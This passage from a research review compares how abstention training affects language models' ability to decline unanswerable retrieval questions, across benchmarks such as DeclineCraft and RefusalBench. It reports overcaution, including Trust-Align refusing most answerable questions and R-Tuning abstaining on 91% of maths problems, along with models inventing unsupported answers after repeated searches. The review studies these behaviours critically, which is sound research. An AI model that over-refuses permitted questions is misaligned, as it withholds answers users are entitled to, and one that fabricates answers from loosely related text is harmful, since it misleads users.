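| Plain PPO | 94.6% | 35.9% / 46.9% | 48.5% / 44.1% |
| RSRR | 90.3% | 28.2% / 36.3% | 54.4% / 53.5% |

It is fairer to compare the correct abstentions with the refusals with distractors, because both kinds of context then contain distractors. With distractors present, RSRR's refusal rate on answerable questions was 19 percentage points higher than the untrained model's. Dropping answers at random to reach the same attempt rate would have given a correct abstention rate of about 71%, so the extra refusals were far from random.

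Rajapakse and de Rijke attribute plain PPO's high abstention score largely to over-refusal, and consider RSRR better calibrated. But adding the relevance term reduced correct abstentions as well as wrongful refusals, as a lower threshold for answering would. When all the documents were supporting, both trained models were right on about 76% of the questions they attempted, going by average rates, so RSRR's extra correct answers came, on average, from attempting more questions. The relevance term may work partly as a bonus for answering, since reasoning that builds towards an answer probably looks more relevant than reasoning that explains why there isn't one.

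RSRR's effect differs greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On BeerQA, the training dataset, it seems to have improved judgement. Correct abstention rose from 68.3% to 95.8%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 7.5% to 8.8% without distractors and from 9.9% to 16.2% with them. On StrategyQA, correct abstention rose from 61.7% to 99.3%, but wrongful refusals without distractors rose from 9.2% to 54.6%. Rajapakse and de Rijke suggest that the model refuses because the StrategyQA documents don't always state the needed evidence directly. They accept some over-refusal to avoid unsupported answers in fields such as medicine.

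With distractors, the reported rate of wrongful refusals on StrategyQA is even higher, at 85.6% for RSRR and 92.1% for plain PPO, against 17.2% for the untrained model. But RSRR also reportedly answered 34.5% of the same questions correctly. A model can't both refuse a question and answer it correctly, so RSRR's two rates shouldn't add up to more than 100%. They may come from different prompts. The true size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though the 54.6% without distractors has no such conflict and is still high.

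Even on BeerQA, some of the rise in correct abstention may just be better formatting, because the training rewarded using the tags that the scoring requires.

### How DeclineCraft builds its questions

*DeclineCraft* tests trained models on questions they were not trained on. Thakur and colleagues saved 2,642 *Minecraft* wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, then gathered another 170 pages that editors created later. The models can search only the older pages, so the 700 questions about facts from those pages are answerable and the 300 about facts from the later pages are not.

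Both kinds go through the same steps:

1. Qwen3.5 122B writes a short player scenario from random older passages, such as riding a horse across the plains and jumping a fence gate.
2. A search finds passages related to the scenario, in the older pages for an answerable question and in the later ones for an unanswerable question. The program picks one of the top five at random, for example a passage on copper horse armor.
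3. Qwen3.5 lists facts from that passage that are missing from a comparison text. For an unanswerable question, this text is the three most similar older passages.
4. The program picks a fact at random, and Qwen3.5 writes a question that requires it, here how many armor points copper horse armor provides.
5. Gemma 4 31B checks the result against ten retrieved older passages. It keeps an answerable question only if they contain the answer, and an unanswerable one only if they don't.

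The researchers also reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand and removed 21 malformed ones, such as one about a creeper with a diamond sword. A filter rejected questions with words like "new" or "recently". They then trained a simple classifier to tell answerable and unanswerable questions apart from their phrasing, with item names removed. It ranked them correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

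The scenarios make abstaining harder because they draw the search towards familiar pages. When Thakur and colleagues removed them, the average correct abstention rate of ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, with almost no change in attempts. The same model's correct abstention rate can therefore vary with the test.

A model may also have memorised a fact that is missing from the documents. To check for this, the researchers asked the unanswerable questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B did best, at 19.8% correct, although its published knowledge cut-off is earlier than every later page. They conclude that these correct answers are best explained as guesses from older game rules. For example, a model may assume that a copper tool accepts the same enchantment as an iron one. The benchmark expects models to abstain in these cases, so it penalises some reasonable guesses.

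### Models trained to abstain, and models without that training

Thakur and colleagues tested two sizes of Trust-Align, the 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1*, and the Qwen2.5 models from which these were trained. The table also includes some ordinary released models. The figures marked ≈ are derived from the relation between accuracy over all answerable questions and accuracy on those the model attempted.

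| With retrieved documents | Attempt rate | Correct abstention rate | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ≈96% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 89.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ≈98% | 35.7% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.9% | 75.7% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 87.7% | ≈61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 96.0% | 73.7% | 72.6% |
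| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 78.7% | 87.7% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4% | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 95.7% | 83.3% | 72.6% |

The Trust-Align 7B model appears extremely cautious. It abstained on 401 of the 700 answerable questions. The untrained model scored 52.4% on those 401, only a little below its 57.9% on all 700, so the trained model was not mainly abstaining on questions that the untrained model would have got wrong. Its abstentions lost the equivalent of about 210 correct answers, and it was no more accurate on the questions it did attempt.

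Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a similar pattern without any change to its weights. Switching off its thinking mode raised correct abstention by 14 points and lowered attempts by 17, while accuracy on attempted questions barely changed.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moves models along a trade-off between attempting questions and abstaining correctly, rather than beyond it. They define the trade-off line, at each attempt rate, as the highest correct abstention rate that any of the other models reached at that attempt rate or above. All three trained models lie on or near this line. This isn't much of an achievement for Trust-Align, because a model that refuses every question also lies on the line. If Gemma 4 31B dropped more than half its answers at random to match Trust-Align 7B's attempt rate, it would correctly abstain on about 92% of the unanswerable questions.

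The same line makes Abstain-R1 look worse than it is. As Thakur and colleagues acknowledge, the line compares different systems and doesn't show what one model could do with a different threshold. A better baseline for Abstain-R1 is the untrained model with the same prompt. The prompt alone raised Qwen2.5 3B's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7% and lowered attempts by about 22 points. Training then raised correct abstention by another 12 points and lowered attempts by only 2.8 points. Dropping answers at random until attempts fell by the same amount would have raised correct abstention by about one point. This suggests that training did improve the model's judgement, although most of the overall gain in correct abstention came from the prompt.

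Gemma 4 31B shows that a model can abstain often when evidence is missing and still attempt nearly every answerable question. "Untuned" here means only that nobody gave it extra abstention training after its release. Its developers may have included some before then. Gemma had a small advantage in this test because it was used to check the questions, and that check removed any where its label differed from the intended one. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no part in building the test, also did well.

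Bigger or newer models were not reliably better at abstaining. Across 20 open-weight models, the rank correlation between total size and correct abstention was −0.24 (p = 0.31), while the correlation between size and accuracy was +0.60. Across all 27 models, the correlation between release date and correct abstention was −0.16 (p = 0.42). It would be +0.47 (p = 0.01) if premise denials, in which a model denies that the item exists, counted as abstentions. Newer models decline to answer more often, but many do so through these denials.

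### Does DeclineCraft treat Trust-Align unfairly?

*DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory, so it can penalise the Trust-Align model for following its documents-only rule and refusing when the documents lack the answer. That rule could justify at most about 63 of the 401 refusals, because the search returned the passage with the answer for 91.0% of the answerable questions.

The documents-only rule matters more when retrieval is worse. In another experiment, Thakur and colleagues gave several ordinary models one passage per question and told them to answer only from it. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the right passage, so many of those refusals were correct under the rule.

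A better defence of Trust-Align is that the test was unfamiliar. Trust-Align was given the benchmark's prompt, while Abstain-R1 got the prompt from its own training, and neither model had trained on *Minecraft* questions. Unfamiliar questions also made RSRR refuse more. The unfamiliar test may have made Trust-Align's over-refusal worse, but the Llama 3 version had already attempted only about two thirds of the answerable questions in Song and colleagues' own test on ASQA.

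### Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents

Abstain-R1 has a different mismatch, because it learned to recognise when the question itself is missing information. One example asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. The model first had supervised training on 4,600 examples, including some reading comprehension, and then GRPO training on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

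For an answerable problem, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". For an unanswerable one, abstaining earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. Let s be the chance that the problem is answerable, p the chance of then solving it, k the reward for a correct abstention and w the penalty for a wrongful one. Answering is better when

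s > k / (k + p + w).

With k = 1 and p = 0.5, the threshold is 67% without the penalty and 40% with a penalty of 1. *Abstain-R1* reports results for different values of the penalty on a test of about 2,900 questions from several fields.

| Qwen2.5 3B | Wrongful refusals | Correct abstention | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 23.2% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
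| Supervised training only | 17.3% | 51.9% | 55.4% |
| Full training, no penalty | 36.2% | 82.4% | 46.1% |
| Full training, penalty of 0.5 | 22.8% | 63.9% | 57.1% |
| Full training, penalty of 1 | 20.4% | 68.1% | 57.2% |

Removing the penalty raised both correct and wrongful refusals and lowered correct answers by 11 points, so that part of the reward works much like a threshold. Training as a whole had a different effect. Compared with the untrained model, Abstain-R1 correctly abstained 59 points more often and wrongly refused only 1.6 points more often. The untrained model is a poor baseline, though, because it output "I don't know" more often for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. It did much better with five examples in the prompt, but Abstain-R1 still correctly abstained 8.9 points more often and wrongly refused 2.8 points less often.

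This agrees with the *DeclineCraft* result that a prompt produces much of the change and training adds a smaller improvement that a higher threshold for answering can't easily explain. If anything, the *DeclineCraft* result is more impressive because the training used no retrieved documents.

### The replies from RBA and TruthRL

In Li and colleagues' test, RBA eliminated unsupported answers with little or no loss of accuracy. It also scored 100% on abstention F1, so it abstained on practically none of the questions that had support. These results are what we would expect if training improved the model's judgement. Raising the answer-only model's confidence threshold could have achieved the same only if its confidence already separated contexts with and without support almost perfectly, and Li and colleagues describe that separation as weak.

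Another reported measure needs no fixed threshold. It ranks a model's responses by confidence and averages the error rate over every possible coverage, so lower is better. The answer-only model scored 0.486. At its error rate, a useless ranking would score about 0.67 and a perfect one about 0.31, so its confidence gave some indication of which answers were correct. RBA scored 0.037, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. RBA's correct abstentions evidently count as successes, because it could cover 87% of cases with 10% error when only half were answerable.

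The main weakness of RBA's evidence is that its test contexts closely resemble its training contexts. RSRR also did well on its training dataset, but it did much worse on StrategyQA.

Wei and colleagues argue that TruthRL's abstentions reflect the limits of its knowledge rather than excessive caution. Its results on CRAG partly support this. If the model trained with the binary reward had dropped answers at random until it attempted as few questions as TruthRL, it would have answered about 46% of questions correctly and 30% wrongly, while TruthRL answered 57% correctly and 19% wrongly. But dropping the binary model's least confident answers would also beat dropping answers at random, and Wei and colleagues didn't compare TruthRL with that.

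Their test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is stronger evidence against general over-caution. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%, up from 83.0% before training. When the same original model was trained with R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. R-Tuning also increased over-refusal in Zhou, Huang and colleagues' tests. Abstention training can therefore cause severe over-refusal, but it doesn't always do so.

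### A comparison at equal attempt rates

None of these studies compares a trained model with its untrained version across a range of thresholds. For each question, researchers could compute the difference between the log-probability of the model's best answer and that of an abstention. They could then vary the cut-off on this difference and plot the correct abstention rate against the attempt rate for both versions. If the trained model's curve is higher at attempt rates of, say, 95%, 90% and 80%, training has improved its judgement. If the curves coincide, training has only moved the threshold. If the trained model's curve is lower, training has made its judgement worse.

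The untrained model should get the best available prompt, since prompting alone worked so well for Qwen2.5 3B. The trained and untrained models need the same documents and the same rule about answering from memory. The researchers should also report accuracy on attempted questions, because two models could attempt the same share of questions while one attempts harder ones or uses the documents less well. For closed models that don't provide probabilities, several prompts of varying strictness could produce a rougher curve.

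The test should include some datasets that the training didn't use, or a method like RSRR might pass on BeerQA without being tested on StrategyQA. It should also be large enough to detect small differences between models. With 300 unanswerable questions, as in *DeclineCraft*, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance.

Based on the results so far, RBA would probably have the higher curve on contexts like those it was trained on, and Abstain-R1 might have a modest advantage more broadly. Trust-Align would probably do no better than its untrained version on *DeclineCraft*. If the trained and untrained curves matched, a developer could skip the training and get the same behaviour from a prompt or a threshold.

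## Whether trained abstention carries over to other kinds of missing evidence

RBA got its perfect score on test contexts built the same way as its training contexts. If it learned to tell whether documents support an answer, it should also abstain when evidence is missing in ways its training never included. But it may have learned only to recognise one kind of failed search, in which case it should go back to answering when the failure looks different.

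The original test can't distinguish between these two expectations, because every context contained either all of the supporting documents or none. Li and colleagues therefore tested the same trained models on other kinds of unsupported context.

### RBA on unfamiliar gaps

The table shows how often RBA answered questions it should have declined. The answer-only model answered 100% of them in every row. The railway examples are invented, and those in the last three rows are guesses based on the names of the conditions.

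| What the context lacks | Railway example | RBA answered |
|---|---|---|
| All support, keyword search | passages on Dahl's novels and Blake's drawings | 0% |
| All support, embedding search | passages on other safety leaflets for children | 0.1% |
| All but one supporting document | the board was the publisher; no closing date | 83.1% |
| The fact itself, "seen" wording | "The board later closed; the year is not stated." | 97.6% |
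| The fact itself, new wording | "No record survives of when the board closed." | 76.5% |
| The fact itself, negated statement | "The board did not close in 1997." | 99.3% |

The embedding search shows that RBA didn't depend on a quirk of keyword search. When the supporting documents were present, RBA also answered as accurately as the answer-only model (62.1% against 61.7%). But the contexts used to test abstention still contain no supporting documents, so the evidence is missing in the same way as in training.

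Keeping one supporting document is a harder test. A model could learn to answer only when all the necessary evidence is present, or whenever any of it is. Both rules give the right response to every RBA training context, so the training can't favour either. On the half-complete contexts, a model would answer none under the stricter rule and all under the looser one. RBA answers 83.1% of them, which is much closer to the looser rule.

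Some of those answers may be better than they look. If the surviving passage gives the board's dates but not the publisher's name, "2001" is in the text, and a model could reasonably guess that a railway board published a booklet on railway safety. Li and colleagues don't separate contexts that lack the first step from contexts that lack the last one, and they don't report how many of the unsupported answers were correct.

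The results for single missing facts are harder to interpret. The labels "seen" and "unseen" are puzzling because the training set described in the paper has no such statements, and RBA did worse on the "seen" wording. On the "unseen" wording, its three training runs ranged from 66% to 95%, so the median of 76.5% is a rough estimate. Still, RBA answered most questions in all three conditions. Perhaps the model treats a sentence that mentions the board, its closure and a year as support, even when the sentence denies that the board closed that year.

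The paper's opening illustration shows RBA abstaining when a notice says that something has moved to a new room but doesn't name the room. The example is closer to these failures than to RBA's successes, because the notice is about the right event and lacks only one fact. RBA seems to reliably detect when no document bears on the question, which is a narrower skill than judging whether the documents are enough to answer it.

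### Other models tested outside their training

Zhou and colleagues also tested this directly, using their models for questions about dates and periods. In those questions, the passage is usually about the right person or organisation but may not cover the period asked about. One example asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, though she had divorced in 1965. The researchers then tested the models on other datasets, including a SQuAD 2.0 sample with 1,531 unanswerable questions.

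| Qwen2.5 model | Correct abstentions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5B, supervised training | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| 7B, untrained | 193 | 19 |
| 7B, supervised training | 1,062 | 330 |

Supervised training on dates raised the 7B model's correct abstention rate on SQuAD from 13% to 69%, though the model also abstained on 311 more answerable questions. The training transferred partially to SQuAD, which supplies a passage as the date task does. It transferred much less to HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, where the same model's correct abstentions rose from 7 to 33 out of 240 and its abstentions on answerable questions rose from 44 to 134.

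After reinforcement learning, the small model abstained on fewer than 1% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions, whereas a similarly trained model had abstained on 38% of the unanswerable questions about dates. The untrained version was poor at telling which SQuAD passages contained an answer, since it also abstained on over a thousand answerable questions. But reinforcement learning seems to have stopped the model from abstaining instead of making its abstentions more accurate.

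*Abstain-R1* is the main evidence that trained abstention does carry over. Its model became better at refusing unanswerable questions on two benchmarks it had not seen in training. It also improved on *DeclineCraft*, even with the prompt held fixed, although its training used no retrieved documents. So training on questions that lack a premise can help a model abstain when its documents lack a fact. The variety of the training questions may have helped, but nobody has tested this.

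### Defects that most training sets leave out

Most of the training sets described so far contain one kind of gap, a missing fact. *RefusalBench* covers six kinds. Its single-document version starts from 100 questions that all the frontier models in the study answered correctly. Language models then alter the passage or the question to introduce a defect.

| Defect | Railway example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | the passage no longer gives the closing date |
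| Contradiction | one sentence says 2001, another says 2003 |
| Ambiguity | two boards appear, and "the board" could be either |
| False premise | the question asks when the board's Mars division closed |
| Wrong level of detail | the question asks for the day, the passage gives the year |
| Not a matter of fact | the question asks whether the board deserved to close |

Each defect comes at three intensities. At the lowest, a competent reader can resolve the problem, so the model should still answer. For example, a passage written in 1999 that describes the board as still operating doesn't contradict a closure in 2001. At medium and high intensity, the model should refuse. Four language models checked every altered example, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document version and 88.3% of a sample from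 the multi-document version.

All the models coped with missing information but nearly always failed when the level of detail was wrong. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which counts a refusal as correct only if the model also picks the right reason from a list. Models often picked "missing information" for other defects. A model that declines because the passage doesn't give the day has done what a user would want, but it fails the test if it picks "missing information" as the reason. GPT-4o rarely failed to refuse when it should have, but it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time.

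Labelling doesn't explain everything. On the single-document version, models refused less often when the defect was subtle. With several documents, they failed to refuse in many more of the cases where they should have.

*RefusalBench* examines the effect of training only by comparing the supervised fine-tuned and DPO versions of OLMo 2, an open model family. The DPO version refused correctly more often at every size, with the largest gain (3.4 times) at 7 billion parameters. That was also the only size at which the DPO version answered less accurately, so some of the gain there may be extra caution. Refusal accuracy remained low, from 5.1% for the smallest DPO model to 19.3% for the largest. The models received general post-training rather than training on the six defects, so the comparison shows that training affects refusal but doesn't test whether abstention learned on one defect carries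 over to another.

Researchers would first have to agree on how a model should respond to contradictory documents. Li and colleagues hold that a model should not refuse just because documents disagree, if the correct support is present. An RBA model that followed its training perfectly could therefore fail the contradiction questions in *RefusalBench*.

### Questions that the documents answer in part

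A user may ask a question with several parts when the documents cover only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot from November 2026, scores each part of such questions separately. It has five three-part questions on subjects such as UK visas and university admission. Each question comes with six versions of the reference material, which cover one, two or all three parts.

Some versions make it easy to draw an unsupported inference. In one, the user asks whether visa applicants must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. According to the material, the surcharge is compulsory and family members have the same entitlement as the main applicant, but it doesn't specify what the payment buys. A reader could easily infer that healthcare is free for the applicant and family.

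Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence of instruction, to answer only from the material and say when it didn't cover a part, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama then also withheld answers to 7% of the parts it could have answered, up from 1%.

This success is consistent with RBA's failure on half-complete contexts. The question parts in the pilot rest on separate facts, so an uncovered part is much like an ordinary question whose answer is missing. The railway question depends on a chain of facts, and the model has to work through the chain to notice that the date is missing. The instruction may also matter. Li and colleagues tested RBA with its training prompt, and an explicit rule about incomplete evidence might have lowered the 83.1%.

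The errors that remained in the pilot were mostly overstatements. The model turned a statement that "many" job sites prohibit bots into an unqualified "no", and it presented a typical test score as the required one. Training a model only to choose between answering and abstaining doesn't directly teach it to avoid these errors, because the right response is to answer and keep the qualification.

Overstatements are also hard to score. As the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an unsupported claim in 2% and 8% of the instructed models' covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% and 19%. The author's own labels matched those of Sonnet, the stronger judge, on only 22 of 30 parts. A standard measure of faithfulness to the documents did not help, because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

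### Models that keep searching

Searching again after noticing a gap should help if the missing passage is in the collection. If it isn't, each new search returns more related text that doesn't answer the question.

Thakur and colleagues tested this on *DeclineCraft*, whose unanswerable questions concern facts that the searchable pages can't contain. The models began with the usual five passages and could request up to two more rounds of retrieval if they judged these insufficient. Mean correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. It fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none. Accuracy on answerable questions changed little, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

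One question asks about the different forms of the Sulfur Cube, a creature the game's developers added later. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly said that the context didn't contain the answer. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, replied that this was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'", and listed three sizes. The Sulfur Cube has twelve forms, which depend on the block it absorbs.

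*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with questions that no search could settle. Some ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some have a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out something essential (the capital of "Georgia", which could be the country or the US state). Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%.

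That average overstates the typical loss because one small model, Hermes 3 3B, had an unusually large drop in its rate of correct abstention, from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average rate for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly. The effect of longer searches is clearer. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its correct abstentions kept falling.

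### Why more text might reduce abstention

The simplest explanation is that every extra passage is another chance to find something that looks like an answer. Suppose each related passage has a 5% chance of offering a tempting wrong answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n passages does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 23% for five passages, 40% for ten and 54% for fifteen. The 5% is invented, but the Magma Cube page is a real case of such a passage.

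Several results fit this explanation. When Thakur and colleagues gave 11 models ten passages from a single search instead of five, mean correct abstention fell from 56.8% to 51.7%. Repeated searching lowered it further, to 44.9%. Zhou and colleagues found that a model abstained less as they added extracted facts to its prompt, on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

Abstention may depend more on how closely the retrieved text relates to the question than on how much text there is. When Xie and colleagues replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the models searched more, but correct abstention stayed at about 50%. With live web search, which is more likely to return something that resembles an answer, correct abstention fell to 46.5%.

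The researchers also sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. Models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when they retrieved only the first kind, and on 89% to 99% when they retrieved only the second. This is a correlation, and the questions that turn up the second kind may be easier to recognise as unanswerable anyway. When the researchers added documents of the second kind to the collection, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked these documents low.

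Repeated searching may also do harm because a model that is asked after each round whether its evidence is sufficient has several chances to say yes by mistake. If it makes this mistake independently 10% of the time in each round, it will make it at least once in three rounds 27% of the time. The prompt in *DeclineCraft* has the model judge whether the context is enough to answer, but not whether to stop trying. Thakur and colleagues don't claim to know which part of the procedure causes the fall, since further rounds change the queries, the amount of text and the number of judgements together.

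Nearly all the models in these search experiments had not been trained to abstain, so the results show that the task is hard but don't show that training fails. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align and Abstain-R1 with only a single search. Zhang and colleagues did train search agents to abstain, but they tested them on ordinary multi-hop questions and didn't separate searches that had found the evidence from those that hadn't. Prompts can recover some of the loss. In six models with search, a few examples of good abstention raised the correct rate from 50.2% to 63.4% but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

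### How to tell the two expectations apart

RBA's own training could be extended with one more term. Let C½ be a context with some of the supporting documents and some distractors, but not enough to answer. The loss for each question would become

L + δ ℓ(a₀ | C½),

where L is the original RBA loss, a₀ is the abstention sentence and δ is the weight of the new term. This would very probably reduce answers to half-complete contexts, because the model would now train on them. The informative result would be its effect on negated statements and new wordings, which would still be absent from training. If RBA kept answering those, it would have learned to recognise one more kind of failure. If it began to abstain on them, it would have learned something closer to what support is.

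In a fuller experiment, researchers could train models on contexts that lack all support, one link, the right period or the right level of detail, omitting one kind of gap each time and testing on it. They would compare each model with one trained on the omitted kind, to show how much there was to learn, and with one trained only on contexts that lack all support. They would need several training runs because RBA's three runs differed so much on new wordings.

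The tests also have to rule out general caution. Each unsupported context should be paired with a nearly identical supported one, such as the same passage about the board with and without its closing date. A model that checks for support will abstain only on the unsupported context, while one that has simply become more cautious will abstain on both. The missing evidence should sometimes concern the first step of the question and sometimes the last, so that the presence of the final answer in the context doesn't confound the results.

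To test abstention under repeated search, researchers could give models with and without abstention training the same fixed sequence of passages, instead of letting each model choose its own queries. The models would see five related but insufficient passages, then ten, then fifteen, and finally the passage with the answer. A parallel sequence of unrelated passages would separate the effect of length from the effect of related content. A model that has learned to recognize whether passages support an answer should abstain until the final passage is added, and then answer correctly.
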